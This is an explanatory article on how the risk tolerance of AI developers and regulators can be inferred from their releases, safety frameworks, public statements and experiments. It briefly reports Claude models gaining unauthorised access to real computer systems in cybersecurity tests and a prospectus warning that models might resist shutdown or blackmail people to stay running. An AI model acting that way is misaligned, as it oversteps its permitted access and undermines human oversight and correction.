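# Inferring the risk tolerance of AI developers and regulators from their decisions

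## What risk tolerance is, and why one decision does not show it

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a named harm that a decision-maker would accept in return for the benefits at stake. The decision-maker may be a person, a committee, a company or a government agency. Since the late 1960s, engineers, psychologists and economists have tried to measure risk tolerance for hazards such as nuclear power, aviation and mining, and the same methods now apply to artificial intelligence. AI companies decide whether to train, release or withhold models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and governments decide what those companies may do. Outsiders usually have to infer these decision-makers' risk tolerance from what they say and do.

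### A release under a changed rating

On 1 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a language model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. In the accompanying test report, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low rather than very low". It had rated the same risk as very low when it released another model, Claude Opus 5, in July.

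Anthropic said it changed the rating because of uncertainty. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. But Anthropic also said its arguments "likely still support" the older rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

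Anthropic released this model despite a risk it called "low." If the rating was sincere, the company's tolerance for this model was above whatever probability it had in mind. But Anthropic attached no number to "low," which might mean one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The two releases also don't show that Anthropic became bolder over the summer. Its tolerance may have been well above both ratings all along, or it may have risen because the newer model promised larger benefits.

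### The release rule

A little algebra makes the gap in the evidence exact. Suppose that a release brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if the harm occurs, both measured against holding the model back. Let p be the decision-maker's belief, meaning the probability that it personally assigns to the harm, which may differ from an outside analyst's estimate. A decision-maker who weighs outcomes by their average value expects (1 − p)B − pL from releasing and zero from holding back. Releasing is better when

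(1 − p)B > pL, that is, when p < p* = B / (B + L).

The threshold p* is the risk tolerance for this harm at these stakes. With B = 1 and L = 99, p* is 1%. If L is 999 instead, p* falls to 0.1%.

A release therefore shows only that p was below p*. A developer who believes the probability is 0.01% and tolerates 1% would release, and so would one who believes it is 5% and tolerates 10%. The difference matters to anyone trying to influence them. If the true probability is 5%, good evidence of this would stop the first developer, who had underestimated it. The second developer already knows the risk and would release anyway unless the stakes changed, for example through a heavy fine.

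A refusal gives the reverse inequality. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, it implied that p was above p* for a general release of that model. Both p and p* may have changed between that refusal and the September release, because the models, safeguards and expected benefits all differed. The two decisions together therefore don't establish a narrow range for the company's tolerance.

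Safeguards give some extra information about risk tolerance. Anthropic set the filters on Fable 5.1 that block dangerous cybersecurity requests with a wide margin, and accepted that they would also block some harmless uses. Suppose that a safeguard reduces the benefit by c and the probability of harm by d. It is worth having when d(B + L) > c, so a decision-maker who adopts it must have a p* below dB/c. A developer who gives up 2% of the benefit to cut the probability of harm by 0.1 percentage points shows a tolerance below 5%. The decision to release alone can never give such an upper limit. But d is again the developer's own belief, and outsiders rarely know it.

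### Risk attitude

Unlike the decision-maker considered so far, many people do not weigh outcomes by their averages. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both value the fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as the mediocre one, and both put the chance of getting a table there at about 50%. Although they agree on these values and probabilities, Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one.

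Nate and Kate differ in risk attitude, which is how far a decision-maker departs from judging options by their average value, for example by giving bad outcomes extra weight. Clatterbuck and colleagues also compare two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but almost nobody would regard them as equivalent.

Economists commonly build risk attitude into the value of the outcomes. In expected utility theory, the analyst converts each outcome x into a utility u(x) and then averages the utilities. A standard form of u is constant relative risk aversion:

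u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(x) = ln x when γ = 1.

The parameter γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. At γ = 0, the decision-maker judges options only by their average outcomes. As γ rises, losses count more relative to gains of the same size.

Take a developer whose present position is 1. A successful release would raise it to 1.5 and a failure would cut it to 0.1. The highest acceptable probability of failure is the one at which releasing and standing still have equal expected utility:

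p* = [u(1.5) − u(1)] / [u(1.5) − u(0.1)].

For γ = 0 this is 0.5/1.4, or 35.7%, which is the release rule with B = 0.5 and L = 0.9. For γ = 1 it is 0.405/2.708, or 15.0%, and for γ = 2 it is 0.333/9.333, or 3.6%. The tolerance falls by a factor of ten between γ = 0 and γ = 2, although the stakes are the same. The table also includes a worse failure, which leaves the developer with 0.01.

| γ | Highest acceptable probability if failure leaves 0.1 | If failure leaves 0.01 |
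|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 33.6% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.3% |

Whether failure leaves a tenth or a hundredth of what there was hardly matters to a decision-maker with γ = 0, but it matters a great deal to one with γ = 2. If failure leaves nothing, its utility is minus infinity for any γ of 1 or more, so no probability of failure above zero is acceptable. An analyst who applies this formula to human extinction therefore has to set a floor above zero for what failure leaves, and for a risk-averse decision-maker that choice largely determines the answer.

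Different combinations of attitude to risk and stakes can also lead to the same decision. In the example, the decision-maker put the loss at 0.9 and had a limit of exactly 1 in 28, or about 3.6%. Another decision-maker with γ = 0 who put the loss at 13.5 would have the same limit and make the same decision.

The γ model is convenient, but Clatterbuck and colleagues do not favour building risk attitudes into utility. They cite a pattern the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to sums of money can produce both preferences, so no value of γ can.

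### Three unknowns behind every decision

Each decision thus depends on three unknowns: how probable the decision-maker believes harm to be, how they count the stakes, and their attitude to risk. The stakes and the attitude together determine the risk tolerance, and the decision shows only whether the believed probability of harm was above or below it.

Psychologists divide the problem in a similar way. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) models a person's willingness to take a risk as perceived benefit minus b times perceived risk, where b is the person's risk attitude. This explains why the same person may look bold in one part of life and timid in another. Someone who puts savings into volatile shares but refuses to ski may have a single risk attitude and think that skiing is dangerous and shares are not. A company that is relaxed about cyberattacks and strict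 about pathogens may likewise have one risk attitude but see pathogens as more dangerous. In that case, an observer who compared only its decisions would wrongly infer two attitudes.

Observing more decisions of the same kind does not solve this problem. Any set of releases that fits a decision-maker who believes the risk is low and tolerates little of it also fits one who believes the risk is higher and tolerates more. To tell the two apart, an observer needs information from outside the decisions, such as a credible statement of what the decision-maker believed. The inequality is also too strict for real organisations, which sometimes choose the worse option by mistake. Models of soft-optimal choice allow for such mistakes by assuming that decision-makers pick better options more often, but not always.

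### Starr's accident records and Fischhoff's questionnaire

From the beginning, researchers in the field disagreed over whether to watch people or ask them. Analysts infer revealed preferences from choices with real consequences, and stated preferences from what people say in documents and surveys or choose in hypothetical cases.

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" from accident records. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that his method assumed society had already reached, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any activity. If so, the risks people live with are the ones they find acceptable. Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit for several activities and found patterns that looked like laws. The acceptable risk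 grew roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable. For the same benefit, people accepted voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The death rate from disease appeared to serve as a yardstick for other risks. The method would appeal to a regulator, who could estimate the benefit of a new technology and read its permissible death rate off a curve.

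Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different curves. Part of the evidence for the cube law came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But a miner in a perfectly safe mine would still earn a wage. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for the basic job and kept only what might be pay for danger, the relationship became roughly a straight line. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit made risk grow with the power 1.8 of the benefit. For involuntary ones it was about the sixth power, based on only three data points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electricity). The two fitted curves crossed, so they gave little support to a constant ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risk. The data points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a person,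 while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another method that they thought no less reasonable.

One of their objections is that people decide whether to take up an activity based on how dangerous they believe it is, while accident statistics measure how dangerous it actually was. In terms of the release rule, Starr had substituted the measured frequency of harm for p. Anyone who takes an independent estimate of AI risk, notes that a company released its model anyway, and concludes that the company accepts that much risk could be making the same error.

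Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues replied to Starr in 1978 by asking people directly how much risk they would accept. Their participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who repeated the study online in 2013 with 83 people from across the United States, describe the procedure. Some participants judged the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns, and others judged the risk of death. Each group gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable as it was or could acceptably be riskier, and by what factor. Dividing perceived risk by that factor gives an acceptable level of risk.

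On average, the 2013 participants who had judged risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer and nuclear power 2.5 times safer, and they would have let commercial aviation become somewhat riskier. Those who had first thought about benefits wanted motor vehicles to be only 4.7 times safer. The groups were small, so this gap may be due to chance, but we would also expect it if the earlier questions influenced the later answers. Participants also agreed only weakly with each other. On a scale where 1 means that everyone ranks the items identically, agreement was 0.50 for benefits and at most 0.28 for how much safer things should be. An average of such varied answers is a poor description of what "the public" tolerates.

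Slovic and colleagues report that people in studies of this kind think the current risks of most activities are too high. If so, Starr's premise is false, because the risks people live with are not the ones they would choose. The questionnaires did support one of his claims, that people will tolerate higher risks from activities they see as highly beneficial. Voluntariness was one of several influences on that tolerance, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

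Asking has its own weaknesses. Participants face no consequences for careless answers, and Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones. The scores are also relative, so they can rank nuclear power against skiing but do not give a probability to compare with p*. And companies and agencies have reasons to sound careful that anonymous volunteers do not have when they publish their positions, for instance in a frontier safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards).

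### Who wants an estimate

Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, called the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in managing hazardous technologies. If that level were known, designers would have a clear target. Regulators could settle the question of values once, when they set the standard, and leave technical staff to check compliance. The public could judge how well it is protected without studying the engineering.

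Several groups want to know the risk tolerance of AI developers. Critics want to compare the risk that developers accept with the risk that the public would accept. Regulators need to know whether a proposed limit would have any effect, since a limit above a developer's own tolerance would not change its decisions. Forecasters predicting whether a company will pause after a worrying test result need to know its tolerance as well as its belief about the risk. Insurers also want to measure this tolerance, but insuring a developer changes it. If an insurer agrees to bear half of a loss of 99, the developer's own L falls to 49.5, and p* rises from 1% to about 2%.

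Fischhoff doubted that there is a single level of acceptable risk. When the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the standards of government and independent bodies, it could not identify a fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. The acceptable level depended on the severity and reversibility of the harm, compensation, whether people had chosen the exposure, and what they got in return. Fischhoff thought this was sensible. A driver accepts more danger to overtake a slow car and less by waiting to drive until well after the bars have closed, and no reasonable person would want the same limit for both decisions.

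He proposed instead to test whether a technology's benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasted a worker who chooses to live by the factory gate, for the cheap housing and short commute, with a child whose parents could not afford to move away when the factory arrived. The two may face the same probability of harm. A developer's p* likewise depends on the benefits and losses that the developer counts, and other people may face different ones. Somebody who bears part of the loss and receives none of the benefit has a tolerance of zero, because B is zero for them.

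## What developers and officials say they would accept

The easiest way to learn a developer's risk tolerance would be to read its own documents. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks. Executives and researchers have also publicly estimated the probability of catastrophe, and experimenters have used questionnaires and gambles to measure the risk attitudes of politicians and civil servants.

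### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names a few kinds of catastrophe, usually including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. For each, it describes capabilities that would make the catastrophe more likely and tests new models for them. If a model has such a capability, the company must add certain safeguards before it goes further. Some frameworks also require the company to stop if the safeguards are not ready.

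OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model in the first tier gives little advantage over a search engine. A model in the second gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model in the third can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Applying safeguards that may be unnecessary shows some caution but, like the wide margin on Anthropic's filters, it does not by itself quantify the company's risk tolerance.

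These tiers are capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a general form of risk threshold in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They found that companies did not appear to have such thresholds.

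Companies use capability thresholds because they can test a model for capabilities, while the probability of harm also depends on conditions outside the model. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%. The probability of at least one success in a year rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. If forty groups try with the model's help, the probability is about 4%, although the model and its test results are the same. A capability threshold therefore implies a risk tolerance only when combined with estimates of who will misuse the model and how often, and companies seldom publish these.

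### The case for naming a probability

Regulators in older industries do state acceptable risks as probabilities. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

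Koessler and colleagues argue that AI companies should set such limits too. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that its risk must be acceptable. It also lets the company spend its safety budget consistently across dangers and change its safeguards as better ones appear. Outside observers could also compare an explicit limit with the company's later decisions.

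The difficulties are serious, and Koessler and colleagues admit them. Estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. A general-purpose model has many uses, good and bad, and someone must decide how to weigh its harms against its benefits. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a company may release a model only when the estimated probability is below 0.1%, its staff will be under pressure to keep the estimate below that figure.

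Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. In the example with ten groups, a company that accepts a 1% yearly probability of a successful attack can let its model raise each group's chance of success to at most about 0.1%. The company then looks for the capability at which a model would exceed that figure. Koessler and colleagues think the risk threshold should inform the decision but not determine it, at least until the estimates improve, and that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set such thresholds.

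Some researchers have suggested specific numbers. *Responsible Scaling*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes limits from 0.01% to 0.00000001% a year. The highest limit is a million times the lowest, so a company that adopted this range would still have to make nearly all of the difficult choice itself.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere's the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

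Scores for defining a risk tolerance were even lower. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity or described a process for setting one, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

Several companies did specify how bad an outcome must be to count as severe. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold for deliberate misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept. In the release rule, these definitions describe the event that p refers to but do not give a value for p*.

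A low score does not necessarily mean a high tolerance for risk. xAI ranked third for stating a tolerance but last, with 5%, for the safeguards it promised. Anthropic ranked first overall but scored below 10% for stating a tolerance. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies had written down, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than on paper.

Anthropic's low score may partly reflect its candour. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, noted that the company described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic kept a list of dangerous capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations. Google DeepMind declined to attach explicit acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, saying the thresholds were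 exploratory.

### The 2026 versions

Most of the leading companies revised or added to their documents in 2026, partly because new laws required it. Several now give a number for severity, usually close to the one in a legal definition. California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk using a threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

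| Document | Harm it covers | Words for likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage | "foreseeable and material" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats, or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | "reliably low" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | "foreseeable and material" |
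| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | "foreseeable and non-trivial" |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | A list of catastrophic outcomes in each field | "could substantially contribute" |

Readers could interpret these phrases as very different probabilities. One company might set the threshold for a non-trivial probability at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and both could publish the same sentence. OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for most of its risk categories and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. In explaining how it decides what is acceptable, it refers to risk tiers, safety margins and the scale and probability of harm, but it gives no figure for the probability.

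Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would explicitly determine whether a risk is acceptable as part of its assessments, and in April 2026 it added a lower tier of capabilities to track. According to the Future of Life Institute, the two tiers correspond to "severe" harm and "significant but not severe" harm, and the company describes neither in detail.

Companies can define thresholds precisely when they choose to. Anthropic says that one of its thresholds is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in part because of automated research. Anthropic can observe both of these conditions, but nobody can observe the probability of a global catastrophe, and an estimate of it would be easy to criticize.

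Developers also have a legal reason to describe acceptable risk with adjectives rather than numbers. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that wrote "0.1% a year" would give prosecutors and critics something to check. The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, asks its signatories to set clear and measurable criteria for accepting risk.

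The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. None of these four had published its own framework. The reviewers chose their own weights for the criteria, so these grades do not show whether the frameworks had improved since the SaferAI study. The institute still advised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds quantitative or measurable.

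### Marginal risk

A company can also change whether a stated limit applies to absolute risk (the probability of catastrophe with its model in the world) or marginal risk (the amount its model adds, given what other developers are doing). In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both had clauses that let the companies consider competitors when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. Meta's highest threshold likewise applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

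Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to an attacker, who needs only one. The yearly probability of a catastrophic attack is 2% if any of the models is available and 0.5% if none is. If any one company withdraws its model, the probability stays at 2%, so each company's marginal risk is zero. All five could keep a promise never to add more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk, while together they add 1.5 percentage points.

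The release rule needs a small change to cover this case. Let p₁ be the believed probability of catastrophe if the developer releases, and p₀ the probability if it holds back. Releasing is better when

(1 − p₁)B > (p₁ − p₀)L.

If p₀ is zero, this is the original rule. If p₁ equals p₀, the right-hand side is zero, so any benefit justifies a release, however bad the catastrophe. A developer who reasons this way can have a very low risk tolerance and still release a model in a very dangerous world.

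Anthropic's policy has moved towards this reasoning in stages, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep its own risks at an acceptable level, and turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

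Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this, though they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also report Anthropic's view that the old rules gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anyone who took the company's silence as a sincere statement of belief could therefore have been misled, even though the rules were meant to make its risk tolerance clear.

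The new policy requires more of the information that an outside observer needs. Anthropic now promises to report every three to six months on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must also explain how its models compare with its competitors'. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission. The policy does not require the report to put numbers on p₁ and p₀, which would come close to revealing the company's tolerance.

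The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and that some of them cited the behaviour of competitors. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. The pledges have also lost most of their value as evidence of risk tolerance. A promise to stop at a given level of danger, if believed, put an upper limit on the risk a company would accept, but a promise to stop only if everyone else does sets no such limit while others continue.

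### Public probabilities of catastrophe

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares his estimate with other well-known ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has given estimates as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that things had a 25% chance of going "really, really badly".

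These figures do not all describe the same event. Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes that leave most people alive, and only Hubinger's figure has a ten-year limit. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, built by AI systems that help create ever more capable successors, so his 10% is not the p in a decision about whether to release the latest version of Claude.

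More importantly, these estimates are all beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is. A person may think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and regard even a 0.001% chance as intolerable. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is a good reason to be alarmed by the estimates, but it does not show that the people who give them find such a risk acceptable.

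A developer may believe that the probability of catastrophe is 10% if they keep building AI, and keep building it anyway. Under the rule for marginal risk, what this decision implies about their risk tolerance depends heavily on what they think would happen if they stopped.

| Believed probability if they stop | What continuing implies |
|---|---|
| 0% | They count the catastrophe as less than 9 times as bad as success is good |
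| 9% | Less than 90 times as bad |
| 11% | Nothing about their tolerance, since they believe that continuing reduces the risk |

Many critics interpret such statements as in the first row, which assumes that the developer could prevent the danger by stopping. On that assumption, a developer who continues must consider the loss less than nine times as bad as the benefit is good, or less than three times with Amodei's 25%. This would be damning, because few people would say that of a loss that includes the death of everyone alive. But people at these companies commonly deny that they could prevent the danger by stopping. Their answer may be self-serving, but it means that a high stated probability does not necessarily imply a high tolerance for risk.

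Statements about stopping together are more revealing. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called a race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured voluntary steps to slow down, as well as binding rules for all companies. If every developer stopped, p₀ would be much lower. Somebody who prefers a joint pause to joint progress therefore has a tolerance below the risk that they see in joint progress. A developer who put that risk at 10% would be showing a tolerance of less than 10%. (A pause only delays the benefits, however, so the B in this comparison is smaller than the total value of AI.)

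By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies attached conditions that several companies in several countries would have to meet at once, and did not define what would trigger a pause. A company could therefore endorse the option of pausing and never decide that a pause was needed.

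It also matters who holds the belief. Hubinger does not make the final decision on Anthropic's releases. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve its risk reports and the plans that depend on them. Also, when people like Coxon resign because they think the risk is too high, the remaining staff will on average be more willing to accept it, even if no individual has changed their mind.

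### Anthropic's prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must warn investors about what could go wrong. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

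The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing was unusually long. It took up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at about 69,800 words, compared with about 15,600 for Meta.

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits. They lose little by mentioning an unlikely danger and may lose a lot by leaving it out, so this length is a poor measure of either fear or recklessness. The warnings also concern harm to the investment, which means a stranger's death in an attack counts only through its effects on Anthropic. In the passages that Mint quotes, Anthropic says safety incidents could bring regulation and damage its reputation, and so "adversely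 affect our business".

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal company. Journalists, by contrast, found the prospectus startling. Both reactions make sense, because a prospectus has to sell shares as well as provide legal cover.

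Similar pressures affect other public statements about risk. Some observers dismissed Hubinger's statement as fear marketing, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Warnings can also help a company that wants stricter rules for its competitors or wants to recruit people who worry about safety. But alarming statements can also frighten customers and investors and invite lawsuits and unwelcome regulation. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause extinction and that commercial pressure was one reason they kept developing it. His remark is somewhat more credible because it was poor marketing. No standard correction can convert the probability a speaker states publicly into the one they hold privately, because even the direction of the bias varies between speakers.

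### Gambles and questionnaires

Experimenters can remove some of these pressures. They promise anonymity, give everyone the same choices and often pay real money according to the results.

The most widely used gamble comes from Holt and Laury (2002), *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Participants make ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first choice and rises by ten percentage points each time. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the safer lottery four times, then switches. A more cautious person switches later. If they take the safer lottery six times, their risk aversion γ, introduced with the release rule, is between about 0.41 and 0.68.

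In the earlier example, the developer's position would rise from 1 to 1.5 after a successful release and fall to 0.1 after a failure. With γ between 0.41 and 0.68, the developer would accept at most a 21% to 27% probability of failure. But these figures assume that people treat the fate of a company, or of a great many strangers, the same way they treat a few dollars. Holt and Laury's results give reason to doubt this. Participants became clearly more cautious when they faced real payments at least twenty times larger, but their choices changed little when the large payments were hypothetical, as any catastrophe in an experiment must be.

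A questionnaire is simpler. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk, Huffman and colleagues (2011) studied about 22,000 Germans who had rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The researchers then asked another 450 adults the same question and had them choose between lotteries for real money. On average, people who rated themselves more willing to take risks chose riskier lotteries. But researchers cannot convert such a rating into an acceptable probability. A chief executive who answers 7 reports more willingness to take risks than someone who answers 4, but has not specified any harm or benefit.

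### Experiments on politicians and civil servants

Regulators and legislators might handle risk differently from other people, because of their training or the kind of person who seeks office. Experiments on them have mostly used a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original study, 72% of participants chose the certain programme. Tversky and Kahneman told a second group that 400 people would die under that programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

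In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested staff of the World Bank and of the British government's development department. Although their job is to give impartial advice based on evidence, their attitude to risk also depended on whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen, Soroka and colleagues (2018) found strong framing effects among serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were also more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep a policy presented as the status quo, and to continue one that had already cost a lot.

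Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, got a somewhat more reassuring result from an experiment with 46 Dutch members of parliament. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the same direction as other people, but less. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few participants, though 46 is a large sample for an experiment on national legislators.

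An official may have no single p* if their choice can change with the wording. An agency could describe a ban on a model as a certain loss of medical benefits, or as certain protection from an attack that the model might have assisted. The same official might permit the model under the first description and ban it under the second. An observer who saw both decisions but not the wording would conclude that the official's tolerance had changed.

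The tendency to favour the status quo also makes risk tolerance harder to infer. An official who leaves an existing model on the market but would refuse to license an identical new one accepts a risk in one case and rejects it in the other, partly because one model was already on the market.

These experiments mostly tested people on their own, but agencies and companies usually decide after discussion. Banuri and colleagues ran a further experiment in which policy professionals discussed a problem together, and found that discussion may reduce some of the biases. Inferring an agency's risk attitude from its staff's average answer would therefore be a mistake.

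### Choosing the next question

Busy officials and executives will not answer a hundred questions about gambles, so each question has to provide as much information as possible. In adaptive questioning, a computer uses a person's answers so far to choose the next question that should reveal the most about them.

Suppose a regulator's tolerance for a certain harm is equally likely to be 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, and one answer in ten is wrong. The computer could ask whether the regulator would permit a model with a 3% chance of causing the harm. Only a regulator with a 10% tolerance should say yes, so the answer will probably be no, and the computer will learn little from it. Asking about a 0.3% chance is better because it splits the four possibilities evenly. The expected information gain is 0.53 bits for the second question and 0.41 bits for the first.

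Suppose the regulator says yes to 0.3%. The probability that its tolerance is 10% rises from 25% to 45%, as does the probability that it is 1%, while the probabilities of the two lower values fall to 5% each. The most useful next question is about 3%, because it distinguishes between 10% and 1%. If the regulator says yes again, the probability of a 10% tolerance rises to 88%.

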